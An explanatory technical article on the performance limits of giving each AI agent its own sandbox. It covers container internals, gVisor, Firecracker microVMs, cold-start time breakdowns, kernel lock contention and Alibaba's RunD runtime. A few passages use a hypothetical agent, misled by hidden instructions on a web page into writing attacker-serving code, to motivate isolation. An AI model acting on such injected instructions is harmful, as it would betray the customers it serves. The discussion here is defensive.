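# Scaling limits of one container per AI agent: request rates, warm pools, unikernels and hardware enclaves

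## What is per-container isolation for an AI agent?

Per-container isolation means running each piece of an AI agent's work in its own container. A container is a group of processes that has its own view of files, network and processes but shares the server's operating-system kernel with everything else on the machine. An AI agent here is a language model plus a harness, the program that sends the model its context and carries out the actions specified in the model's output, such as running a command or editing a file. Cloud platforms run many agents on one server, often for unrelated customers.

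Suppose an accounting firm's agent is reconciling a client's ledger while a retailer's agent tidies a product catalogue on the same server. Each model writes a short Python script, and its harness runs the script immediately, without human review. Either script may contain a bug that deletes any files it can find. The retailer's agent may also have read a web page with hidden hostile instructions and be writing code that serves an attacker. If both scripts ran as plain processes under one user account, the retailer's script could open the ledger. Wu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ParaCell*, describe agents' actions as dynamic, partly untrusted and drawn from outside sources, so they consider a sandbox (any isolated environment in which an agent's code runs) essential to hosting agents.

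The model usually runs outside the container. *Tide* (Wu, Liao and Gu, 2026) describes hosted agents whose harness, working files and tool processes are all inside the sandbox, while a separate service runs the model. Isolation therefore applies to what the agent does on a computer and doesn't affect what the model computes.

### The parts of a container

Programs access files, devices and the network through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. All containers on a server share one kernel, and several of its features work together to keep them separate from each other.

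Namespaces give a container its separate view of the system. The Linux manual page *namespaces(7)* defines a namespace as a wrapper around a system-wide resource that makes the processes inside appear to have their own instance of it. Linux has eight types, covering process numbers, mounted file systems, network devices and ports, user and group identities, the machine's name, message queues between processes, clocks, and the root of the cgroup tree. When the retailer's script lists the running processes, it sees only its own, and the folder that holds the ledger is absent from the file system it sees.

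A script can use up the memory that other processes need even if it can't see them. Linux prevents this with control groups (cgroups), which limit and track the resources a group of processes uses. The *CGROUPS(7)* page of the Linux Programmer's Manual lists separate controllers for processor time, memory, disk input and output, and the number of processes a group may create.

The container's files come from an image, a stack of read-only layers that hold the operating system's tools, the language runtime and the application. Each new container adds one thin writable layer on top. When a process changes a file from the image, the storage software first copies that file into the writable layer, so the original stays unchanged for other containers. In an example from Docker's *Storage drivers* guide, five containers started from one 7.75 MB image share a single copy of it, and each takes up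 zero bytes of its own until it writes something.

Containers usually also have a filter on system calls. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes this filter as a Linux container's most important security boundary and also its weak point. A trivial program needs 15 different system calls, and the paper cites a count of 224 for a typical Ubuntu installation. A narrow filter breaks software, but widening it to avoid this leaves most of the kernel exposed. This tradeoff is harder for agents than for most software because nobody knows in advance what program the model will write. Flaws in the shared kernel have also repeatedly let code escape from containers.

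### One sandbox for what?

"Each agent gets its own container" doesn't specify how much work one container handles. *SoK: Agentic Skills*, a 2026 survey, treats this as the key design question for sandboxing. Four answers are common.

A platform can create a new sandbox for every tool call, meaning each action the model requests. This leaves the least behind for later actions to find, but it adds the most overhead. According to *Sandlock* (2026), which proposes a lighter way to confine single processes, images and namespaces can be excessive for a Python script that runs for 50 milliseconds.

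A sandbox per task lasts from the user's instruction to the finished result. According to the review *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), coding agents in the style of OpenAI's Codex give each task a dedicated cloud sandbox with its own network restrictions, resource quota and copy of the files.

A per-session sandbox lasts for a whole conversation with one user, including the pauses. Files and variables from one step are still there for the next, as most users expect of an agent. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on the container-management system Kubernetes, recommends these short-lived sandboxes because a sandbox that persists across users lets material from one session contaminate another.

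The coarsest unit of isolation is the customer. Amazon Web Services (AWS) used it in the first version of Lambda, its service for running short functions on demand. Each customer had separate virtual machines, and each function ran in its own container inside them. A weakness in the container layer could expose a customer's functions only to that customer's other functions. Agache and colleagues report that AWS abandoned this design partly because containers trade off security against compatibility, and partly because it was hard to pack work efficiently into fixed-size virtual machines.

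The load on the platform depends heavily on the unit of isolation. A conversation with three tasks of twenty tool calls each needs sixty new sandboxes if every tool call gets its own, three if every task does, and one if the whole session shares a sandbox.

### From creation to destruction

To run the accounting firm's script, the container runtime, which creates and manages containers, follows the standard sequence in the Open Container Initiative's *Runtime and Lifecycle*. The platform gives the runtime a unique name for the container and a bundle, which consists of a configuration file and a root file system. On the *create* command, the runtime builds the environment described in the configuration, with its namespaces and resource limits, but must not yet run the user's program. The *start* command runs the script, which reads the ledger, writes its result and exits, unless the platform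 stops it first with *kill*. On *delete*, the runtime undoes what it did at creation.

Two details of the sequence affect isolation and cost. Creation and start are separate commands, so a platform can finish building a container before it has a script to put in it. Deletion removes only what creation made. That includes the writable layer and any half-finished copy of the ledger in it, but not a shared folder that the platform attached from outside, which keeps whatever the script left there.

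Sandboxes that serve a session go through the same stages but last much longer. AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents* describes the cycle on Bedrock AgentCore, the company's agent-hosting service. The platform creates a sandbox when it receives the first request with a new session identifier, and it sends later requests with that identifier to the same sandbox, which is active while it works and idle in between. By default, the platform destroys the sandbox and clears its memory after 15 idle minutes or eight hours in total. If another request then arrives with the same identifier, the platform starts a new sandbox, which has the old files only if the customer has set up storage that outlasts the session.

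### Boundaries from weakest to strongest

An ordinary process is isolated only by the operating system's file permissions and memory protection. A container also restricts what the process can see and limits the resources it can use, but its code still calls the host's kernel directly. The stronger designs all put a layer between the agent's code and that kernel.

gVisor, which came out of Google, does so in software. It is a second kernel, written in the memory-safe language Go, that runs as an ordinary program on the host. Its central component, the Sentry, intercepts every system call from the container and handles it itself. When a script asks for its own process number, for instance, the Sentry looks the number up in its own table and the host's kernel never hears of the request. Some operations do require the Sentry to make system calls of its own, from a short permitted list, but it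 never passes the script's call through. An attacker would have to defeat both the Sentry and the host's kernel, which share no code, as gVisor's developers point out.

Software that needs a kernel feature the Sentry lacks will not run under gVisor, and programs that make many system calls run more slowly. How much this matters depends on the agent. *Caging the Agents* (2026), an account of a healthcare deployment that runs its agents behind gVisor, reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection, while the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to reply. Those agents spend most of their time calling a model. The slowdown would likely matter more for an agent that compiles large programs.

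A virtual machine goes further by giving the agent's code its own complete kernel, the guest kernel, on simulated hardware. The hypervisor is the software that runs virtual machines and controls their access to the real hardware. On Linux, it consists of KVM, which is part of the kernel, and a virtual machine monitor, a separate program that imitates devices such as disks and network cards. The usual monitor, QEMU, has more than 1.4 million lines of code and imitates over 40 devices. A microVM is a virtual machine cut down to start quickly. Firecracker, the monitor AWS wrote for microVMs, has about 50,000 lines and imitates little beyond a network card, a disk, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller. The agent can use every feature of its guest kernel because Firecracker is designed on the assumption that this kernel is hostile. Firecracker itself runs in a restricted environment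 that permits only 24 system calls, in case an attacker takes it over.

Kata Containers offers the same idea to people who already use containers. Agent Sandbox is a Kubernetes project for hosting agents, and its *Kata Containers Isolation* guide shows how an operator can change one field in a configuration file to run each sandbox in a light virtual machine with its own kernel. In a talk reported in InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026), Felipe Huici, who heads the unikernel company Unikraft, dismissed "microVM" as a marketing name that Firecracker launched for a virtual machine.

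Whether microVMs isolate an agent better than gVisor does is less settled than it looks. *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*, a comparison of gVisor and Firecracker, places processes, containers, gVisor and microVMs on a spectrum according to how much work each design moves out of the host's kernel. That spectrum doesn't measure how often attacks succeed. gVisor's developers call virtual machines the gold standard of isolation, but their *Security Model* warns against assuming that virtualization hardware makes a system safer by itself, because much depends on the code that emulates the devices. There is a clearer argument for using either gVisor or a microVM instead of a plain container.

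A unikernel is a virtual machine that contains a single application built together with only the operating-system parts it needs. An enclave is an isolated environment whose memory even the host machine's administrator cannot access.

### Three different protections

People use "isolation" for three things, and a sandbox can provide one without the others.

Protecting the host from the agent means preventing the agent's code from taking over the server. This is the main protection that gVisor and microVMs strengthen. An agent that gains full control inside a microVM controls its own guest kernel but must still break through the hypervisor or the monitor to reach anything else.

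Protecting agents from one another depends on the host being secure, since whoever controls the host can reach every ordinary sandbox on it. But isolation can also fail while the host is secure. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025) reports that in an early version of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, one user's heavy web browsing, with its oversized screenshots, could exhaust a container's resources and crash other users' agents in the same application. Data can also leak through shared parts of the processor, which neither gVisor nor a microVM prevents alone, so AWS runs Firecracker with simultaneous multithreading, a processor feature, turned off. AWS also leaves it to the customer's software to match users to session identifiers, and a mistake there could put two users in the same sandbox even if the sandbox itself works correctly.

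Neither containers nor ordinary microVMs are designed to protect an agent's data from the host. On a Firecracker server, each microVM appears in the host's list of processes, and the host's standard tools work on it. In the memory-saving system that Wu and colleagues built for *Tide*, the host moves an idle agent's memory to disk and back, which would be hard if the host had no access to that memory. AWS does not routinely let its operators into production Firecracker machines, but the accounting firm has to trust AWS to follow that policy. Enclaves and confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the hypervisor can't read it, are designed to reduce the need for that trust.

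None of these protections stops an agent from misusing what its owner has given it. If the sandbox holds the password to the firm's bank account, any hostile code running there has it too. In the same talk, Huici advised keeping credentials out of the sandbox and having a separate program on the host add them to outgoing requests.

### What hosted platforms use in 2026

The large hosts have mostly stopped using plain containers to isolate agents from different customers on shared machines. AWS gives every AgentCore session its own microVM. It does the same for each session of its code-execution tool, keeping one microVM across several tool calls. E2B and Vercel Sandbox, two commercial services that rent out sandboxes for agents, also run on microVMs, according to *SideKernel* (2026). InfoQ (2026) reports that Microsoft's Foundry creates a virtual machine for each session of a hosted agent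 and restores the agent's files when the user comes back.

*Tide*, by Wu and colleagues, goes further and implies that every major agent platform works this way, including OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Vertex AI Agent Engine. But it specifically names only AgentCore and E2B as microVM users, so the wider claim is best read as a description of the trend. Some platforms also offer units larger than a microVM. AgentCore now has an option that gives a session an entire rented server instance, and AWS lets the agent run there with full administrator rights because no other agent shares the instance.

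## Where does the time go when one sandbox is created and destroyed?

When a request arrives and no sandbox is ready, the platform has to create one, which is called a cold start. Before the accounting firm's script can read the ledger, the platform must choose a server, get the container's image onto it, build the container, start Python inside it and load the libraries the script uses. Most of these steps can't start until the previous one finishes, so their times add up. In *SpecBox*, Zhang, Wo and colleagues (2026) timed the cold starts of 32 sandboxes that hold tools for agents. Most took 2 to 4 seconds on average, and the heaviest took nearly 20.

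A short job can finish in less time than its container takes to start. In *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines*, Niroula, Shan and Ding (2026) ran several benchmark functions of the kind that cloud services run on demand. Starting the container took about 65% of the total run time.

The Linux features that isolate a container cause only a small part of the delay when one container starts alone. Copying files, loading libraries and the platform's own setup work usually take far longer.

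### Choosing a server

*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the platform on which the Chinese company DeepSeek trains and tests agents handles a request for a sandbox. One service checks that the caller is allowed to create a sandbox. A second rules out servers that are unhealthy or lack the necessary hardware, samples a few of the rest at random and picks the least loaded of those. A program on that server then creates the sandbox if there is room and rejects the request if there isn't.

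The decision itself takes little computing, but a request can wait a long time before the system makes it. *Firepool* (Goyal, Jha and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that gives LinkedIn's agents and training jobs their sandboxes, many of them with graphics processors (GPUs). An early version could wait up to three seconds before checking its queue. A job with a sandbox already prepared took 1.85 seconds to start, including 1.27 seconds waiting for the next check. After LinkedIn made the system respond as soon as a job arrived, the same start took 0.59 seconds.

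### Fetching the image

If the chosen server has no copy of the image, it must download the layers from a registry, the store that holds images, and unpack them onto its disk. This can take longer than all the other steps combined. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) built an image with a base layer, a Python runtime layer and a custom layer containing three popular libraries (pandas, PyTorch and NLTK). They then started a container from it on a server that had none of the layers, over a 1 gigabit per second link. The sandbox was ready after 17.4 seconds, of which 15.0 were spent downloading and unpacking the custom layer and 2.1 starting the container and importing the libraries.

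Those 15 seconds depend on the speed of the link and the size of the libraries, and PyTorch is large. GPU images are larger still, typically 10 to 30 GB at LinkedIn. Goyal and colleagues found that sandboxes whose image was not yet on the server took an average of 1.3 to 3.4 minutes to create with one GPU, and 1.7 to 7.5 minutes with eight. LinkedIn cannot keep every image on every server because a server's disk holds only a handful of them.

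DeepSeek's servers read image data from a shared file system as the sandbox needs it, so a container can start before most of its image has arrived. When Huang and colleagues switched to downloading whole images first, completion took 1.7 times as long. Loading on demand also cut the total data written to disk by 57%, but a program may have to wait for the network when it first opens a file.

A platform can also start from a small image and install whatever packages each script needs. This avoids a large download, but the script still has to wait for the installation. When Sivaraman and colleagues tried this on 1,535 data-science scripts, the sandboxes took 7.31 hours in total to become ready, or about 17 seconds per script. With one large image that already contained nearly all the packages, the total was 2.07 hours, or just under 5 seconds per script. Choosing between the two approaches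 is harder for agents because their needs emerge as they work. In 31% of 6,833 recorded agent sessions, the agent imported new packages after its first turn.

Once the image is on the server, its size hardly affects how long a container takes to start. Khan (2026), in *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance*, started containers from three images of up to 155 MB on a cloud server with a solid-state disk. All three took between 554 and 568 milliseconds, and the largest was slightly the fastest. The type of disk mattered more. The smallest image took 568 milliseconds on the solid-state disk and 1,157 on a hard disk.

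### Building the container

The runtime then assembles the container's file system from the image's layers and mounts the special directories that programs use to inspect the system. This step takes 10 to 800 milliseconds according to *TrEnv-X* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which measured the setup time of each part of a container to decide which parts a platform could recycle.

Most namespaces take little time to create. In the TrEnv-X measurements, the namespaces for clocks and process IDs took under a millisecond. Khan measured about 8 milliseconds for creating namespaces, with almost no difference between the two kinds of disk, which suggests that the work uses only the processor.

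The network is the exception because it is slow to set up. A new network namespace has no connection to anything, so the platform must also create a virtual network card and link it to the host. Huang and colleagues report in TrEnv-X that the whole network set-up takes 80 milliseconds to 10 seconds. The range is so wide partly because set-up takes longer when many containers start at once. Niroula and colleagues let a new container join the network namespace of one that was already running, which shortened the start by about 50 milliseconds. The two containers then share a network, which is acceptable only if neither is a threat to the other.

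In the TrEnv-X measurements, creating a cgroup takes 16 to 32 milliseconds, and moving the container's process into it takes another 10 to 50. The move is slow because the kernel must take a lock that covers all the processors. Niroula and colleagues traced the wait for this lock inside runc, the small program that Docker calls to create a container, and found that runc sometimes spent half its run time blocked.

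In tests, runc took 44 milliseconds on a virtual machine with one processor and more than 60 on one with several, and the processors were mostly idle during that time. With several processors, runc finished about 6 milliseconds sooner when an unrelated program kept them busy, because they did not have to wake up first. Faster processors would therefore help less than a shorter wait for the lock used in cgroup changes, and a Linux build option that favours those changes can reduce that wait.

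Leaving out the cgroup step made runc 27% faster, and leaving out the system call filter saved about 30 milliseconds. Together with the 50 milliseconds for the network, these savings exceed runc's 60 milliseconds, so they must refer to different baselines and can't all be subtracted from that figure. The network test, for example, used a full Docker container.

Khan concludes that speeding up namespaces or cgroups would gain almost nothing. This is roughly right for a single container started through Docker, where cgroup work would take about a seventh of the 568 milliseconds even at the top of the TrEnv-X ranges. It is wrong for a platform that calls runc directly, because the total time is much shorter and the cgroup step is a large share of it. Khan also started containers one after another, so the test could not show what happens when containers compete for the same lock.

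### Starting the program and loading its libraries

Starting an ordinary Linux process takes a median of 3.3 milliseconds, according to *Nanvix* (2026), which proposes an operating system for packing many short functions onto one server. Filling that process with what a script needs takes much longer. Huang and colleagues found in *TrEnv-X* that setting up a function's memory with the language runtime, the libraries and the user's code took over 300 milliseconds.

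Importing a data-science library in a new sandbox takes seconds. Sivaraman and colleagues imported pandas, PyTorch and NLTK separately, each in a fresh sandbox, using the public image of Kaggle, a data-science site. The image has many common packages installed, and all sandboxes on a server can share it. Python must compile a library's source into bytecode before its interpreter can execute it. Without precompiled bytecode, the imports took 2.74 to 7.28 seconds, and compilation accounted for 56 to 70% of that. With bytecode already on the disk, they still took 1.00 to 2.80 seconds, because a new interpreter has to load each module and run its set-up code.

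So a shared image removes the download but leaves a wait longer than Khan's entire Docker start. Compiling in advance is an easy gain because it doesn't affect isolation. To remove the rest of the wait, a platform has to start from memory with the libraries already loaded, as Readie does with its snapshots. The same team measured 2.1 seconds for a container start and all three imports together, which looks low beside these figures. The newly unpacked files may still have been in the server's memory, which would have avoided most of the interpreter's disk reads.

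### Checking that the sandbox is ready

A sandbox may not be ready for work as soon as its process is running. Many platforms put a small helper program in each sandbox to receive commands, and they can't send any until it responds. *A Qualitative and Quantitative Analysis of Container Engines* (Baresi, Quattrocchi and Rasi, 2023) measured the time from the start command until the host received a network packet, which each container sent as soon as it could. Docker took about 870 milliseconds on the test machine with each of three Linux images.

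### Where 22 seconds go at LinkedIn

Goyal and colleagues broke down the time taken by 88 pod starts on a production server with Nvidia H200 GPUs. A pod is the unit in which Kubernetes places one or more containers on a server. The 12.2 GB image was already on the server, and they timed each start from the creation of the pod to the first instruction of the job.

| Phase | Median | 90th percentile |
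|---|---|---|
| Scheduling and attaching the GPU | 3.8 s | 12.8 s |
| Platform initialization | 14.0 s | 17.0 s |
| Fetching credentials (part of initialization) | 5.0 s | 8.5 s |
| Mounting storage and checking the image | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
| Helper program ready and job started | 2.0 s | 3.1 s |
| Whole start | 22.1 s | 34.7 s |

The 14 seconds of platform initialization are spent running preparatory containers, which every production pod at LinkedIn must run before the job's own container. One of them fetches the pod's credentials. If the job uses a machine-learning framework, the framework must then set up the GPU for itself, and the table doesn't include that time.

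runc needs only tens of milliseconds, so replacing it with a container runtime that took no time would barely change the total. Delivering credentials faster might save several seconds. But much of this is specific to LinkedIn. A small sandbox without a GPU, on a platform that keeps credentials outside the sandbox, has no device to attach and no credentials to fetch. Even on this server, the figures hold only for pods that start more or less alone, since starting eight together more than doubled the time until they were ready.

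### Boot time and time to first command

Published start times for sandboxes range from a fraction of a second to more than 20 seconds. Much of the difference comes from where each measurement stops. Some stop when a kernel has booted, and others when the sandbox has done something useful.

*Unlocking True Elasticity for the Cloud-Native Era with Dandelion* (2025) puts the boot time of a fresh Firecracker microVM at just over 150 milliseconds. Readie's 17.4 seconds is more than a hundred times as long, but it includes a download and three large imports, so the ratio doesn't show whether microVMs start faster than containers.

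The gap also appears within a single product. Vercel Sandbox has one function to create a microVM sandbox and another to run a command in it. *sandbox benchmarking*, an undated test script with results, timed the two separately while restoring sandboxes from snapshots. In one run, the first function returned after about 1.5 seconds and gave the sandbox's status as "running". The first command, which only printed "hello", then took 6.5 seconds, but took 0.2 seconds when run again. According to the script's notes, the virtual machine was still booting when the first function returned, and the service held the command until the machine could accept it.

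In three further runs, the first command took 1.6, 2.2 and 32.9 seconds. Vercel's documentation at the time advertised a start of 0.41 seconds, which covered only the creation call. A few runs with one version of the software can't establish how fast the service usually is, and Vercel may have changed it since, but they show that a correct start time can leave out most of the wait.

Even "boot time" is ambiguous. The discussion under a Firecracker bug report, *Boot timer calculations do not match my expectations*, gives figures of 8, 43 and 78 milliseconds for a minimal Linux kernel. One participant thought that the 8 milliseconds covered only the step in which Firecracker starts the already prepared virtual processors. The other two figures also include setting up and configuring the virtual machine. *Nanvix* gives a median of 1,055 milliseconds for a first cold start with Firecracker, about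 seven times the Dandelion figure, although both works describe what they measure as the creation of a sandbox. The two teams used different set-ups, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from differences in what they timed and how much from the machines they used.

For an agent's user, the time that matters runs from the request to the first useful instruction. Sivaraman and colleagues come close to this with their "initialization time", which ends only when the sandbox has loaded every module that the script imports. LinkedIn's measurement ends at the job's first instruction, before any imports. Comparing two platforms requires knowing when each measurement starts and ends, whether the image was already on the server, and what the sandbox had to load.

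### Taking a sandbox apart

Teardown begins when the caller stops the sandbox or a time limit expires. The platform kills every process in the container, unmounts its file system, removes its virtual network card and namespaces, deletes the cgroup and erases the writable layer. It has to kill the processes first because Linux only deletes a cgroup that contains no processes.

No published measurement appears to time each of these steps separately. The available figures cover different parts of the work, and most are totals for several steps.

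Baresi and colleagues timed how long containers take to stop. A Docker container that had finished its work and exited by itself took about 0.1 milliseconds, which is too short to include much cleaning up. Stopping a Docker container that was still running in the background took about 0.4 seconds if it was based on the Ubuntu or CentOS version of Linux, and 10.4 seconds if it was based on Alpine, a much smaller version. Two other container engines also took a little over ten seconds with Alpine. The extra ten seconds are probably a grace period. Docker first asks a program to exit, and if the program ignores the request, Docker by default waits ten seconds before killing it by force. A platform that is discarding the sandbox can skip the request and kill everything at once.

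Removing a container is a separate operation from stopping it. *Shielded but Lightweight* (2026) describes a container whose memory Arm processors shield from the host, and reports that removing one takes 0.189 seconds, compared with 0.412 seconds to create it and 1.406 seconds to start it. *Performance Evaluation of Container-based Virtualization for High Performance Computing Environments* (2017) found that commands that included a shutdown were the slowest it tested. Its analysis of the system calls found many that coordinate threads, but no single bottleneck.

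The closest thing to a breakdown comes from LinkedIn, which can reset a sandbox for reuse by the same caller. A helper program inside kills all the job's processes, confirms that they are gone, and empties the working folders and shared memory. The container stays in place, so the reset doesn't unmount its file system or release its network or cgroup. In 130 trials on a test cluster, Goyal and colleagues found that reset time depended on what the job had left behind. The reset took 9.3 milliseconds after a clean job, about 110 milliseconds with leftover processes, 187 milliseconds with 10,000 scratch files, and 1.35 seconds with 8 GiB of data in shared memory. With all three, it took 1.67 seconds.

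The accounting firm does not notice any of this if the server has room to spare, because its agent already has the result and the platform can clean up afterwards. On a full server, the next customer has to wait for the cleanup. In one LinkedIn test with a limit of two GPUs and a new pod for every job, the platform had to delete an old pod before it could start creating one for the next waiting job.

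## Why does creating containers get slower as the request rate rises?

A container starts fastest when it is alone on a quiet server. As the request rate rises, a server typically holds more containers and creates more of them at the same time. Both the crowding and the simultaneous creation slow each start.

Crowding and competition between container creations can occur separately. A server that holds 2,000 idle sessions and starts a new one every few minutes is crowded, but its creations don't compete. Destroying idle sandboxes sooner helps in that case. If the accounting firm's whole staff sets agents to work at nine o'clock on an empty server, the creations do compete, and it helps to spread them over time or over more machines.

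*Nanvix* distinguishes the delay one customer notices from the number of sandboxes a server can start per second. Competition for the host operating system's resources often limits that number, so a platform with a short cold start can still fall behind when requests arrive in bursts.

### Crowded servers and simultaneous starts

In *SEUSS*, Cadden, Unger and colleagues (2019) measured both effects on one virtual machine with 16 processors and 88 GB of memory, running Linux 4.15 and Docker 18.09. Each container held Node.js, a runtime for JavaScript programs, and a small helper that accepts a function and runs it. The team added containers one after another until the memory was full, at about 3,000. The first took 541 milliseconds to create, and the time rose linearly with the number of containers present, to more than 1.9 seconds.

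Containers also took longer to create when several were being created in parallel. Each additional creation in progress added 60 milliseconds to the minimum creation time. With 16 in progress, the 99th-percentile creation time was 4.6 seconds, more than eight times as long as a container took on the empty machine.

In *Efficient, Dynamic Multi-tenant Edge Computation in EdgeOS*, Ren, Parmer and colleagues (2019) proposed an operating system for small data centres close to mobile users, where services come and go constantly. In their test, Docker took a median of 521 milliseconds to start a minimal service, and 574 at the 90th percentile, while copying an existing Linux process took 0.26 milliseconds. They attribute Docker's delay to setting up namespaces and maintaining Docker's own records, and warn that this overhead grows as clients arrive and leave more often.

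Docker itself, as well as the kernel, can slow launches as more containers run. In *Towards a More Reliable and Available Docker-based Container Cloud*, Verma and Dhawan (2017) found that launch times in Docker 1.8 rose linearly with the number of containers running. A container with Redis, a small database, took 0.23 seconds to launch on an empty machine. With 500 containers running, their modified version of Docker cut the launch time by 0.8 seconds, or 53%, which implies that the original took about 1.5 seconds.

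The cause was the Docker daemon, the background program that manages containers. Every container was a child process of the daemon, which kept a thread waiting for each one to exit. The daemon copied itself to launch each container, and copying took longer as the daemon grew. Verma and Dhawan detached the containers from the daemon, which removed about half of the delay without changing Linux.

Cadden and colleagues attribute the slowdown in their own test to the kernel. They argue that Linux can't create and delete containers in parallel because containers rely on many parts of the kernel at once. Their evidence is that Firecracker microVMs did not slow down as much when their number grew. The comparison is weak, because only 450 microVMs fitted into memory and each took over 3 seconds to create. Later work that traced the kernel directly is better evidence for their explanation.

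### Locks in the shared kernel

Linux uses locks to stop processors from changing the same kernel data at the same time. A processor that needs a lock must wait until the current holder releases it. If every container creation needs the same lock, extra processors can't speed up that part of the work.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *RunD*, traced waits for the host's locks on servers at the Chinese cloud company Alibaba, whose service for short functions runs each container in its own microVM. Giving each container its own kernel doesn't remove these locks, because the host still creates cgroups to limit what each microVM uses.

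In one test, the team created the cgroups for 2,000 containers and varied the number of threads that shared the work. Adding threads increased the waiting, even though each thread had fewer cgroups to create. Linux protects cgroups with several global locks, which keep more than ten kinds of resource accounting consistent, so the threads had to work one at a time. By default, a waiting thread also keeps checking the lock instead of sleeping, which uses processor time and delays the thread that holds the lock.

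Li and colleagues used Linux 4.19, but newer kernels have the same kind of problem. The blocking that Niroula and colleagues traced inside runc occurred on Linux 6.8. *TVCACHE* (2026), which speeds up agent training by saving the results of tool calls, reached this limit with Docker. Training on 16 tasks with four attempts at each and ten saved sandboxes could require up to 640 containers within a short time. As simultaneous requests increased, the creation rate levelled off, and then Docker's requests for cgroups and other kernel resources began to time out.

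Network set-up had slowed the same system down earlier. Docker Compose, the tool that started its sandboxes, creates a separate virtual network for each one by default. Creating a stock of networks in advance raised the rate. Many of the tasks did not need a separate network, and skipping it for those raised the rate again.

Networking also has a lock that the whole server shares. Each network namespace has its own routing table, but *IsoRoute* (2026) shows that changing any of these tables requires this lock. Linux also takes the lock when it creates a virtual network card for a new container. In the emulated networks that *IsoRoute* studied, the containers run routing programs that listen for changes. The kernel goes through the listeners while holding the lock, so each additional listener makes other operations wait longer for it. A typical agent sandbox runs no routing program, so the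 scan should take less time, but the sandbox still has to wait for the lock.

Containers also have to wait for each other when mounting file systems. According to InfoQ's *Netflix Uncovers Kernel-Level Bottlenecks While Scaling Containers on Modern CPUs* (2026), Netflix engineers moved to a newer container runtime and found their containers competing for the kernel's global mount locks, a problem they traced partly to the processors' architecture. Wu and colleagues also report in *ParaCell* that containers interfere with each other through shared kernel data, especially on servers with many processors. Moving to a larger server may therefore raise the creation rate by a smaller proportion than it raises the number of processors.

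### Virtual disks and disk bandwidth

Storage was the larger problem at Alibaba. A microVM can receive its files as a folder shared by the host or as a virtual disk. Virtual disks performed better for writing, but the host has to build one for every new microVM. Li and colleagues found that building the disk took about 30 milliseconds for a single start and up to 10 seconds when 200 microVMs started together. Some starts exceeded their time limit and failed.

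Ordinary containers share the physical disk, though they don't each need a virtual one. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), a system for training coding agents, keeps each prepared environment in a compressed archive and unpacks it when a task begins. Unpacking too many archives at once overloads the disk, so the system starts only as many unpacking jobs as the disk's speed allows. The disk speed in its experiments was 2,000 MB per second, so if each job used 100 MB per second, 20 could run at once and the next would have to wait.

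### Processor time and memory on a full server

A server with thousands of containers often has more than 10,000 cgroups. The Linux scheduler, which decides what runs on each processor, goes through all of them to balance the load. Li and colleagues found that this took 7.6% of the whole server's processor cycles, which leaves a crowded server less time for creating and running containers.

Memory limits how many sandboxes fit on a server. When Kata Containers ran a microVM with 128 MB for its function, the microVM needed another 94 MB with Firecracker or 168 MB with QEMU. With 1,000 microVMs on the server, this overhead fell to 71 MB each with Firecracker and 145 MB with QEMU, because the microVMs could share some of the guest kernel's code.

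The microVMs could not share most of the guest kernel's code and read-only data, because Linux rewrites parts of its own code while it boots. In one microVM, the kernel used about 10 MB of code and read-only data and changed nearly 8 MB of that during the boot. Each microVM then needed its own copy of the changed parts, even though they had all made the same changes.

### How RunD starts 200 sandboxes in a second

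RunD, the runtime that Li and colleagues built for Alibaba, changes how the host prepares files, memory and cgroups.

It splits each sandbox's file system in two. The host shares the read-only files as a folder, so all sandboxes use one copy. Each sandbox writes to its own small virtual disk, cloned from a template, which takes up space only for what the sandbox changes. With 200 sandboxes starting together, disk traffic fell from 100 to 8 MB per second, and preparing the file system took 0.2 milliseconds instead of 207. The 207 milliseconds is far below the 10 seconds measured earlier, which was probably a worst case.

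RunD saves about 16 MB per microVM by leaving out guest kernel features that short functions don't need, such as graphics support. It also starts from a kernel image that already contains the changes Linux would make during boot, so the microVMs can share nearly all of it. The memory overhead is below 20 MB per sandbox.

To avoid the cgroup locks, RunD creates a stock of cgroups in advance. Each one combines five kinds of resource control, which usually have a separate cgroup each. When a sandbox starts, RunD renames an idle cgroup, which needs no global lock, and attaches the sandbox to it. When the sandbox finishes, RunD kills its process and returns the cgroup to the stock. In a repeat of the test with 2,000 containers, the cgroup work took 0.09 seconds with one thread and 0.14 seconds with 200, a reduction of 94%. Unlike a warm pool of whole sandboxes, the stock contains only cgroups,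 so it holds no customer's files or memory.

Li and colleagues compared RunD with three versions of Kata Containers on a server with 104 virtual processors and 384 GB of memory. One version, "Kata with a template", copies a microVM prepared in advance.

| Runtime | Time to start 200 at once | Added time to start 10 when 1,000 are present |
|---|---|---|
| Kata with Firecracker | 47.6 s | 10.8 s |
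| Kata with QEMU | 6.85 s | 1.69 s |
| Kata with a template | 2.98 s | 0.41 s |
| RunD | 1.0 s | 0.22 s |

Firecracker comes last here because the host is slow to prepare the virtual disks that this version of Kata uses for it. Li and colleagues credit Firecracker on its own with 150 microVM starts per second on one server.

The sandboxes in this test were empty, so the rate of 200 per second doesn't account for loading customers' code. Production figures are more informative. On a production server of the same type that already held about 800 active sandboxes, RunD started 191 more in 1.6 seconds. The burst came at ten o'clock because many customers schedule their functions to run on the hour.

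In a follow-up paper, *Lightweight and Holistic-scalable Serverless Secure Container Runtime for High-density Deployment*, Li, Wu and colleagues put several containers that run the same function into one microVM, which lets up to twice as many copies of the function start together. They argue that this weakens security only slightly, because malicious code in one copy would be in all the others anyway. That reasoning doesn't apply to agents, because two agents may start from the same image and then run entirely different programs, one of them written under the influence of a hostile web page.

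### A ceiling on the creation rate

The SEUSS measurements show how a small delay per container turns into a limit for the whole machine. Suppose that *k* creations are in progress and that crowding plays no part. Each creation then takes

T(k) = 541 + 60(k − 1) milliseconds,

and the machine completes k/T(k) containers per unit of time. With one creation at a time, this is 1.8 per second. With 16 in progress, each takes 1,441 milliseconds and the machine completes 11.1 per second, so 16 times the parallel work yields only six times the output. With 100 in progress, the rate is 15.4 per second. However large *k* becomes, it can't pass 1/0.060, or 16.7 per second.

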